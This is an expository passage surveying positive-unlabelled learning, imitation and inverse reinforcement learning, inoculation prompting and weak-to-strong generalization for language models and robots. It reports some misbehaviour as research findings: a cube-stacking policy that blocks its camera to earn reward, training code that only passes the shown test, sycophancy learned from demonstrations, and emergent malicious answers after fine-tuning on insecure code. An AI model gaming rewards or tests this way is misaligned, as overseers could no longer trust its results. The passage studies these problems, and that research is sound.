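A weaker assumption, "selected at random", lets the chance that a positive example is labeled vary with the recorded features. That chance is the propensity score, $e(x) = P(s=1 \mid y=1, x)$. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, gives the example of search advertising, where an ad's position affects whether people click on it. An observer who knows the propensity scores can divide each raw score by its own $e(x)$. In the ticket example, $0.8/0.8$ and $0.1/0.1$ both give the correct answer of 1.

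Without those scores, the observer needs another assumption. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods either have to estimate the scores or restrict the labelling process too much. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) adds that modelling becomes impossible if labelling depends on unrecorded variables.

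Sometimes it is easier to change how the data is generated. If the site shuffled its lists so that every acceptable ticket had a one-in-three chance of coming first, the clerk would book each of them with probability $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.8 + \frac{2}{3} \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{3}$. The simple correction would then work, as long as the classifier did not use position.

Selection is probably biased in most cases. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) that selection bias affects most positive-unlabelled data, for instance because people label the examples that are easiest to get or most obviously positive. People who demonstrate a task have similar reasons to show the familiar way of doing it. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for selection bias improved classifiers even when they didn't know how the bias worked.

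### A loss that flexible models can't exploit

Elkan and Noto correct a classifier's scores after training, while Kiryo and colleagues build the correction into the training loss. The class prior $\pi$ is the share of all examples that are good, which is 0.3 in the ticket example. Since 10% of the tickets were booked, $c = 0.1/\pi = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3$, so knowing $\pi$ is equivalent to knowing $c$.

With labels for both classes, the average loss would be $\pi R_p^+ + (1-\pi) R_n^-$, where $R_p^+$ is the loss on good examples when "good" counts as correct, and $R_n^-$ is the loss on bad examples when "bad" counts as correct. Nobody has a set of known bad examples with which to measure $R_n^-$. But the unlabelled data is a mixture of good and bad in known proportions. Count "bad" as correct for everything in it, and the resulting loss, $R_u^-$, is too high by the part that comes from good examples,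 $\pi R_p^-$. Subtracting that part gives

$$(1-\pi) R_n^- = R_u^- - \pi R_p^-.$$

The left-hand side can't be negative, but an estimate of the right-hand side can be. Kiryo and colleagues therefore use

$$\hat R = \pi \hat R_p^+ + \max\big\{0,\; \hat R_u^- - \pi \hat R_p^-\big\},$$

where the hats mark averages over the available data. Like the simple correction, this formula needs the labelled positives to be a random sample of all positives.

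To see why the maximum matters, we can treat the 1,000 tickets as the unlabelled data and the 100 booked ones as the positives, with a loss of 1 for each mistake.

| The classifier accepts | True error | Estimate without the maximum | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 acceptable tickets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the 100 booked tickets | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Everything | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

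The maximum stops a classifier that has memorised the bookings from scoring better than a perfect one. The two tie instead, so moving from the right answer towards memorisation doesn't improve the score. In practice, Kiryo and colleagues also make their algorithm take a step backwards whenever a batch of data pushes the second term too far below zero.

They tested this by training a neural network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Without the maximum, the training loss fell below zero and performance on new digits got worse. With it, the network had a lower final test loss than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits.

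### Discriminators that penalise success

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a learner and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's behaviour, and the learner gets a high reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as a demonstration. Training alternates between the two.

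Training a discriminator to label the learner's behaviour as negative works well while the learner is bad at the task. Once the learner starts to succeed, the discriminator still has to label its successes as negative. Success no longer separates the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations, so the discriminator relies on irrelevant differences such as lighting, and the learner gets a low reward for doing the task correctly.

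*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) instead treats the learner's behaviour as unlabelled. The discriminator then has to tell success from failure, and the loss from Kiryo and colleagues allows for some successes among the learner's attempts. Xu and Denil tested this on a simulated walker and robot arm, with discriminators that received only camera images. The demonstrations came from fully trained policies.

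On the walker, the new method and GAIL both came close to the expert. When the arm had to lift a toy banana, the new method got close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL, even though Xu and Denil had given GAIL extra protection against overfitting. On the hardest task, stacking one cube on another, the new method fell short of the expert but beat GAIL by a wide margin. As the argument predicts, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on during the lifting task but increasingly rejected new ones by the same expert, while the positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted both.

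The class prior here is the share of the learner's behaviour that counts as success. It should rise as the learner improves, but Xu and Denil set it by hand to a fixed value. On the lifting task, a low value made the discriminator classify everything as failure, and a high value made it classify everything as success. A prior of 0.5 worked best. With that prior, the share of the learner's behaviour that the discriminator classified as success rose to nearly 0.5, which may partly reflect the researchers' choice of prior.

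The selection assumption matters here too, because a learner may succeed in a way the expert never showed. Xu and Denil tested a mild version of this problem by changing the shapes of irrelevant objects on the table between the demonstrations and the learner's attempts. The positive-unlabelled methods still did better than their ordinary counterparts. A learner with a different but equally good grip would be a harder test.

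Xu and Denil also use the idea to make a learned reward function safer. The positives are states with reward labels, and the discriminator blocks any reward in states that look too different from them. Without this check, one cube-stacking policy learned to block the camera's view because the reward model gave high scores to images with no visible cubes.

Work on language models, such as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), also contrasts demonstrations with a learner's own output.

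### When some of the positives are bad

All of this assumes that the demonstrator never does anything unacceptable. Suppose instead that the 100 tickets at the top of the page were all bad, and that the clerk booked 80 of them out of habit. The 200 acceptable tickets further down still account for the other 20 bookings. The record is the same as before, with raw scores of 0.8 and 0.1. The observer can infer from the impossible probability of 2.4 that a premise has failed, but not whether the tickets at the top are good ones that the clerk books too often or bad ones that the clerk shouldn't book at all. Someone would have to judge a few of those tickets to find out.

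*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* uses the share of good examples among the unlabelled ones to correct a classifier's measured performance. It extends the correction to data in which some supposed positives are really negative. The correction helps to evaluate a classifier, but it doesn't show which demonstrations are bad.

UID, the method in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reverses the roles by treating the demonstrations as unlabelled and the learner's own behaviour as the known class. It assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrations resembles the learner's current behaviour. It subtracts that share, using a loss much like the one from Kiryo and colleagues, and rewards the learner for resembling the remainder. At first the learner performs badly, so the subtraction mostly removes bad demonstrations and the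 learner imitates good ones.

The researchers tested UID on three simulated robots, using equal amounts of data from one good policy and three worse ones. Adding UID to two existing adversarial methods raised the average reward by 8% to 52%. A method that treated the learner's behaviour as unlabelled and every demonstration as positive, as Xu and Denil do, did no better than ordinary GAIL and sometimes did worse. UID also performed best of five methods in a test with ten human demonstrations of fitting a nut onto a peg, three of which the researchers counted as optimal.

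But according to the accompanying theorem, training reaches equilibrium only when the learner imitates the entire mixture of demonstrations, good and bad. UID therefore changes the order in which the learner picks things up, and in theory enough training would undo the benefit. The early advantage also depends on the learner's first attempts resembling the bad demonstrations more than the good ones, which may not happen when a bad demonstration shows a clerk's well-practiced habit.

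### Finding good behaviour in mixed recordings

A team may have a large archive of mixed quality and a few recordings that it trusts. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, start from a trusted set only 0.1% to 0.4% of the size of the archive:

1. Make artificial negatives by pairing situations with actions that don't belong to them.
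2. Train several classifiers to tell the trusted recordings from these negatives.
3. Score every recording in the archive as a whole, and let the classifiers vote on which ones to accept.
4. Use the accepted recordings as the new trusted set, and repeat until it hardly changes.
5. Clone the behaviour in the final set.

On simulated and real robots, this method sorted 99.6% of recordings correctly on average, compared with 88.3% for the loss from Kiryo and colleagues. When a real three-fingered robot lifted a cube, the cloned policy scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for a policy cloned from the whole archive.

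The high accuracy is less relevant to intent than it seems, because "positive" here means that a particular expert made the recording. In one test, the archive mixed recordings from two experts who performed equally well but had different habits, and the method had to reject the second expert's work. Separating the experts is useful for cloning, since a policy can learn poorly from two mixed styles, but it identifies who acted rather than whether the action was good. For the real robot, Wang and colleagues chose the trusted recordings by reward, so the information about quality came from outside the demonstrations.

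Scoring whole recordings also wastes good parts of bad ones. In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) look for useful segments instead. They train a positive-unlabelled discriminator on one expert recording and a large archive, and use it to pick out recordings that are almost certainly irrelevant. These serve as negatives for a second discriminator, which scores each state. They then clone the archive, weighting each action by the discounted sum of the scores of the states that follow it. An action can therefore get a high weight if it leads towards expert-like states, even if it starts far from them.

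Their main archive held 200,000 steps of expert behaviour and a million steps of random behaviour. About 17% of it was therefore good, and they set the class prior, the assumed share of good behaviour, to 20%. When they deleted up to half of the steps, their method stayed largely stable, while two leading methods often collapsed. Random behaviour is easy to recognise, though, so a large archive of consistent mistakes would be a harder test.

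### What radiologists leave out

Radiologists' reports on X-rays are demonstrations that typically err by omission. If an intensive-care doctor asks whether a tube is in the right place, the report may not mention that the heart is slightly enlarged. A language model fine-tuned on such reports learns to leave out the same kinds of findings.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists to re-examine images from a public collection and compared their findings with the original reports.

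| Finding | Images in which a radiologist saw it | Missing from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 142 | 11% |
| Partly collapsed lung | 55 | 38% |
| Enlarged heart | 32 | 44% |

A finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable, so some of these omissions may be disagreements.

To train a model that reports more of the findings that are present, Kobayashi and colleagues edit each of its draft reports into two versions, one that mentions a given finding and one that doesn't. Preference training then raises the probability of one version relative to the other. If the original report mentions the finding, training should favour the version that mentions it. If it doesn't, they treat the case as unlabelled instead of favouring the version without the finding, as standard training would. They apply the same subtraction to these cases as Kiryo and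 colleagues, with a separate class prior for each type of finding.

They first tested this by deleting 10% to 30% of the mentions of a finding at random. The corrected model still detected about 76% of the true cases, while the uncorrected one missed more of them as the deletions increased. The test favoured the corrected model because random deletion satisfies the selection assumption and they supplied the true class prior.

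Kobayashi and colleagues also studied real omissions, using 500 images that five radiologists had labelled. They compared the cases that the original reports mentioned with those that they left out. For fluid and collapsed lungs, the two groups looked alike. For enlarged hearts they differed significantly, so the mentioned cases were not a random sample, and the correction recovered no more omissions than uncorrected training did. With so few images, the researchers don't claim a statistically certain benefit for the other findings either. But the pattern matches the theoretical prediction that the correction is least useful when people have a systematic reason for what they leave out.

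Kobayashi and colleagues suggest choosing a low estimate when the class prior is uncertain. This gives up some of the benefit but makes the model less likely to produce false findings.

### One trusted answer per question

Companies that run small language models on their own computers often train them on answers from a larger model, the teacher. Plain fine-tuning trains the small model to copy the teacher's one answer, although a maths problem may have several good solutions. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask the teacher for one answer per question and treat it as a known positive. The small model, the student, then writes several answers, which are unlabelled.

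The student then scores each of its answers with the teacher's answer in view. Let $r_k$ be the score of answer $k$ minus the score that the student gives the teacher's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards weights proportional to

$$\sigma(\gamma r_k)\, e^{r_k/\tau},$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ set how sharply the weights favour the best answers. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 1.2$, an answer that ties with the teacher's gets 81% of the weight and one that scores a point lower gets 19%. No answer counts as simply wrong for being different.

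Kou and colleagues' method starts from the same premise as positive-unlabelled learning but uses neither a class prior nor a corrected loss. They measured how often another large model rated the student's answers above those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their method came first in 23 of 24 comparisons across writing, maths and questions about images. The table shows two of the results for a student with seven billion parameters.

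| Training | Creative writing | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| First round of fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| Second round of fine-tuning | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| The student's scores, used in a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| The student's scores, used as weights | 58.8% | 72.4% |

More copying helped in geometry, where answers are right or wrong, but hurt creative writing a lot, where a good answer can take many forms. This fits the premise, but the third row also uses the teacher's answer as a trusted example and did much worse than the fourth. Much of the gain therefore comes from how the method turns scores into training targets.

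The student scores its own answers, and its only outside information is the teacher's answer. If that answer contains a mistake, the student will tend to give higher scores to answers that repeat it. If the student can't recognise a correct solution that uses a different method from the teacher's, it will give that solution a low weight, much as the ticket classifier rejected good tickets further down the page.

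## Learning a reward from demonstrated answers in language models

Fine-tuning data for a language model consists of questions with one good answer each, usually without scores. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy these answers. Several recent methods instead use the answers to infer a reward function. The model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to write ones with higher reward.

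### A reward read off the fine-tuned model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that fine-tuning has already produced a reward function. They treat the fine-tuned model as a Boltzmann-rational writer with $\beta = 1$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of adding token $a$ to the text $s$, including everything that follows, and let $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The Boltzmann formula then gives

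$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, $s'$. The token's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the value of that text, $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$, and substituting this gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The last two terms are shaping terms, which don't change which policy is best, so each token's log-probability can serve as its reward. Li and colleagues also prove that SFT maximises the same objective as a special case of inverse soft-Q learning, an existing IRL method.

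The formula from Cao and colleagues already implied that the log of any policy is a reward function that fits that policy. Under this reward, whatever the demonstrators usually wrote, including their habitual mistakes, counts as what they wanted to write.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token costs something, and a model trained on them learns to stop early. Li and colleagues correct for this with a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

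$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

A token receives a high reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

They tested the method on four models with four to eight billion parameters, using 100,000 questions from Open-Orca, a public dataset whose answers come largely from language models. Each model first went through SFT and then practised on the same questions. One baseline was self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced by Zixiang Chen and colleagues in 2024, which trains a model to prefer the demonstrated answers to its own. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's answers to the SFT model's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, with ties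 counting as half.

| Training after SFT data | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 53.3% | 51.4% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| Extracted reward, given once per answer | 60.3% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 58.0% |
| Extracted reward, given per token | 62.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% | 58.9% |
| Per token, without the halfway copy | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% | 48.1% |

The gains are real but moderate, and they vanish without the halfway copy.

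Suppose a model trained on the train clerk's bookings starts by booking at random. Halfway through training, its mix is about 47/32/22, halfway to the clerk's 60/30/10. The extracted reward is then $\ln(0.60/0.467) \approx 0.25$ for a direct train, −0.05 for a journey with one change and −0.77 for a late-night bargain. Reinforcement learning on this reward pushes the model towards booking only direct trains, as lowering the temperature does, whatever the clerk's goal is.

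Li and colleagues prove that a gain in the extracted reward also means a gain in the true reward if the two rewards are close enough. For answers of $H$ tokens, the true gain can fall short of the measured gain by up to $2H$ times the largest error per token. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the shortfall can reach 10. If all the demonstrators share a mistake, the error could be far larger.

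### Telling demonstrations from the model's own answers

SPIN's contrast between demonstrated and generated answers can also produce an explicit reward, through a discriminator that tells them apart, as in GAIL.

Two writers differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) warned that a discriminator might rely on formatting or a preference for certain verbs. They trained theirs to distinguish a model's answers after fine-tuning from its answers before, so that both sets had a similar style. They then had the fine-tuned model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred these answers to the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones in 68% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary ones in 18%. On helpfulness, the figures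 were 93% and 3%.

An ideal discriminator of this kind would compute the log-probability of an answer after fine-tuning minus its log-probability before. Li and colleagues later computed almost the same reward directly, but they subtracted the log-probability under a model partway through fine-tuning instead of the untrained model.

Wiliński and colleagues limit what the discriminator can see. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. The discriminator $D$ is a simple logistic model of these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. Training maximises

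$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{model's answers}}[\log(1 - D)],$$

and the reward for an answer is $\log D$. Anyone can inspect the weights to see which qualities earn reward. As the model improves, the system keeps refitting the discriminator to its latest answers. A penalty also keeps the model from straying too far from its starting point.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B learned from 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. GPT-5.1, another language model, wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title refers to imitating humans. A third model judged the trained model's answers against those of the original Qwen model, and the table leaves out ties.

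| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | |
| SFT, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 73.8% | |

(Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers. Here each pair contained a demonstration as the better answer and a model's answer as the worse one.)

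The last row is a useful check because two of PARED's eight features already measure quality. Learning from the demonstrations how to weigh all the features worked better than maximising those two scores alone. On another model, Gemma 3 4B, rewarding the two scores directly after SFT worked better, winning 75.9% of comparisons, while PARED won 61.8%.

Inspecting the weights also showed that a discriminator fitted only once used length as a shortcut, giving longer answers higher scores. When Wiliński and colleagues left it fixed, the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a typical answer from the model above a typical demonstration about 92% of the time, but the model's win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the discriminator kept the average length near 648 tokens.

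### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with style differently. Their method, R-AIRL, applies to questions with a short final answer that follows a chain of reasoning:

1. Collect good examples: the expert's reasoning, plus any attempts by the model that reach the expert's final answer.
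2. Collect bad examples: the model's other attempts, plus copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a flipped sign.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability $D$ that a token belongs to a good example, and use $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward.
4. Train the model to earn a higher average reward, then return to step 1.

Both collections contain writing by the expert and by the model, so style alone doesn't separate them.

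Fanconi and colleagues compared R-AIRL with SFT on three models and three sets of questions. People wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Language models wrote those for the other two sets, which covered medicine and a range of academic subjects. The most stable version of R-AIRL used the classifier's score for the last token only, and it beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set. On GSM8K it gained 14 to 16 percentage points over SFT with every model, for example from 70.1% to 85.8%. On the other two sets, the difference ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.7. Scoring every token was riskier, and one model's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 38.4%.

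A model rewarded for matching the official answers did better than last-token R-AIRL in all nine combinations. R-AIRL is meant for cases where no official answers exist, but it relies on the expert's final answers in a similar way. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy on GSM8K was 31% when the classifier ignored whether final answers agreed with the expert's, and 56% when it used that agreement. Much of the useful information therefore comes from comparing final answers, and using that comparison means assuming the expert's answers are right.

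The classifier can also help locate errors. When Fanconi and colleagues altered one step in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in reward was within seven tokens of the change up to 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The alterations were swapped operators and changed numbers, much like the errors in the classifier's training data, so a subtler mistake could be harder to find.

### What happens to a shared mistake

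For the most part, these methods still train the model to match the demonstrator, but they do it through a learned reward. The IRL objective that Li and colleagues start from is satisfied when the model's text has the same distribution as the demonstrations. PARED's discriminator can do no better than chance if and only if the model's answers match the demonstrations in the average of every feature, square and product. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm matched feature totals in much the same way. Learning a reward has practical advantages, because the model trains on its own answers and the designer may be able to see what the reward favours. But neither method contains an assumption that would identify a habit of the demonstrators as a mistake.

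Suppose that human demonstrations agree with a user's false claim 80% of the time and the model's answers do so 20% of the time. If an answer agrees with the claim, an ideal discriminator $D$ puts the probability that it is a demonstration at $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$. If the answer corrects the user, the probability is 0.2. With $\log D$ as the reward, the reward is −0.22 for agreeing and −1.61 for correcting, so training makes the model more sycophantic until it also agrees 80% of the time. The reward favors a common human mistake most when the model rarely makes it. If the model had started at 80%, both kinds of answer would have scored the same and training would not have changed how often it agreed.

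PARED could avoid this if none of its features reflected the flaw, or if the model that rates helpfulness gave answers with the flaw low enough scores. In the second case, the correction would come from that model's ratings, which are information about the goal from outside the demonstrations.

R-AIRL is vulnerable to errors in the experts' final answers. Suppose all the experts believe that a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves a price unchanged. The price is actually 4% lower, but an attempt by the model that reaches the correct answer counts as a bad example. If only a few experts made the mistake, the other demonstrations could still teach the classifier to recognise sound reasoning.

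The researchers treated the demonstrations as good, so the gains reported above don't show how well the methods work when demonstrators share a mistake. The tool-use experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which each demonstrator knew only one tool, comes closer to testing this.

### Asking for the flaw during training

In October 2025, two groups deliberately trained language models on flawed demonstrations, and both proposed the same remedy, inoculation prompting. The designer, who must know what the flaw is, adds a request for it to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the request after training.

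A demonstrated answer that flatters the user is evidence that the model should flatter users, unless the user asked for flattery. In Bayesian terms, the request explains the flaw away. Fine-tuning works similarly. A training step raises the score of a demonstrated token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already assigns to it. If the model assigns a flawed token a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99. If a request for the flaw raises the probability to 90%, the factor falls to 0.10, so the training step changes the model less.

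Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the remedy with four kinds of flaw.

| Model | Flaw in the demonstrated answers | Effect of requesting the flaw in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B | Code that passes only the test shown | With two of four prompts, more correct solutions than before any training |
| Llama 3 8B | Ratings that depend on whether a restaurant review mentions ambiance | The best prompt restored most of the lost accuracy |
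| Gemma 2B | Praising the user's solution as correct | Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced agreement with wrong solutions |
| Qwen-2 7B | Toxic but persuasive replies on Reddit | Four of five prompts reduced toxicity more than adding a safety instruction after training |

The coding result is the most striking because every training answer was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Its ability to find correct solutions must have come from earlier training, since no demonstration contained one. A model without that knowledge would have no way to solve the problems once the flaw was gone.

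Small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly elicits the flaw before training. In four of five cases, how strongly a prompt elicited the flaw predicted fairly well how effective it would be, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This method failed for the Qwen coding model, which followed none of the requests to cheat.

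Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. This added line separated two habits that appeared together in every demonstration.

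They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this with three datasets. A control prompt that only described the model as a writer of code had no such effect. The malicious prompt explained the apparent malice but not the narrow fault, and models trained with it still showed that fault, for example by writing insecure code.

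### What remains after the request is gone

Inoculation makes a flaw less likely but doesn't remove it. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about writing code could bring back misaligned answers, even though the prompt had not appeared in training and didn't ask for malice. Wichers and colleagues found that in two of six models, inoculation made the model more willing to produce the flaw on request. One of the two also complied more often with other harmful instructions.

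We should expect this from a model that has learned to attribute the flaw to a request. But other prompts can resemble the request. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompts with the same keywords or structure can trigger the flaw, as can prompts that tell the model *not* to behave that way. It also cites earlier evidence that inoculation can suppress wanted behaviour.

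The clerk's bookings show how that could happen. If someone trained a model on them and added "Take the first train listed" to every prompt, that request would explain all six direct tickets, including any the clerk chose to save time. The only other ticket that bears on the goal is the late-night bargain, which favours "money", so if the clerk really was in a hurry, the model would lose the best evidence of it.

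Riché and colleagues replace the request with an adapter, a small, removable set of extra weights added to a model. They train one adapter to produce the flaw, then keep it attached and fixed while a second adapter learns from the mixed demonstrations. Afterwards, they discard the first. This works even when no prompt can elicit the flaw, for example because the model refuses to produce hate speech. Across nine test cases, the adapters had a better average trade-off between suppressing the flaw and keeping the wanted behaviour, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. The simplest version also left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did.

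Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, still ask for the flaw in every training example except a small clean set, which shows the wanted behaviour without the flaw. In their main tests, 5% of the examples were clean. They paired these with varied prompts that didn't ask for the flaw, and repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training.

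In all six combinations of model and behaviour, the flaw appeared less under unrelated prompts with this method than with ordinary inoculation. The method also preserved more of the wanted behaviour on average. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less, so part of the benefit came from showing the model how to behave when nobody asks for the flaw. The flaw still appeared when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Answering some of the training requests with clean examples weakened that response, roughly in proportion to the share of requests answered this way.

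Choosing clean examples carefully matters more than having many of them. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put flawed answers into the clean set, the flaw appeared much more often under ordinary prompts, but treating clean answers as flawed did little harm. It is therefore safer to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set. Dymkiewicz and colleagues knew which answers were flawed because they wrote the clean and flawed versions in pairs. With human demonstrations, someone would have to identify which answers had the flaw, and if every demonstrator's answers had it, someone would have to write clean ones from scratch.

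## Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

The coding model trained only on cheating answers could still solve problems because it had learned to program beforehand. More generally, a large language model may already know more about a task than the person demonstrating it. The demonstrations then only have to show which task the person wants done, rather than teach the skill, and a flawed example can sometimes do that.

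### The share of the gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with pairs of OpenAI models. The title is their name for what happens when a strong model outperforms the weaker one that labelled its training data. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, and use it to label new questions.
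2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the score from step 3. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. A student that only matches its teacher recovers nothing, and one that scores 54% has a PGR of −20%.

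Students beat their teachers in almost every test, but by very different margins. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, plain fine-tuning recovered about 25% of the gap on a typical set of language questions. It recovered almost nothing on chess puzzles when the teachers were weakest. It usually recovered about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

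Plain fine-tuning works, which is odd because it trains the student to copy the teacher, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this copying. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the teacher's errors. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes, though larger students copied fewer.

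To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers. For a yes-or-no question, let $f_w$ be the teacher's probability of "yes" and $\hat f$ the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The student then trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat f,$$

usually with $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose the teacher puts 30% on "yes" and the student puts 90% on it. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 30%, which would reverse its answer. The new target is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 65\%$, so the student becomes less sure but still answers "yes".

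This method is close to the label refurbishment used for noisy labels. It raised the recovered share on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% for the most unequal pair of models, but did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was not much bigger than the teacher.

### What the small model stands in for

Burns and colleagues wanted to know how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. They couldn't test this directly because nobody can reliably grade such a system's answers. Instead, they had a small model supervise a stronger one on tasks with known answers, so they could measure what the stronger model learned.

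"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why its results might be too optimistic. A future model will have learned a great deal about how people think, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than these student models imitated a small model's mistakes. The student models had also already been trained on text by people who do these tasks well, which may have made the right behaviour unusually easy to bring out.

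The teacher in these experiments was trained on correct answers to the task the researchers cared about, so its errors came from lack of ability. A model learning from demonstrations must also infer the demonstrator's goal. Even complete information about the country's train timetables and fares wouldn't show whether the train clerk wants to save time or money. Knowledge from earlier training can correct a demonstrator's factual errors, but it helps identify the goal only as far as this person's goals resemble other people's. Of the three tasks, predicting people's preferences is the closest to inferring intent, and the students did worst on it overall.

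In preliminary tests with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked better when the errors were harder for the student to imitate. An error like "take the train at the top of the page" is very easy to imitate.

### Teachers misled by the background

A model that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may identify the animal partly by the scenery. The link between animal and scenery is called a spurious correlation. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student inherits the resulting mistakes from its weaker supervisor.

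Two proportions decide it. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of unusual pictures, such as cows on sand, in the teacher's own training data, and $\eta_u$ their share among the pictures that the teacher labels for the student. Take the simplest case, in which the student has plenty of pictures and its way of representing backgrounds has nothing in common with the teacher's. On a test where half the pictures are unusual, the errors are then proportional to

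$$\text{teacher: } p + m\left(\tfrac12 - \eta_\ell\right)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + m\,(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2.$$

Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the teacher uses, and $m$ measures how different the two kinds of background look to the teacher.

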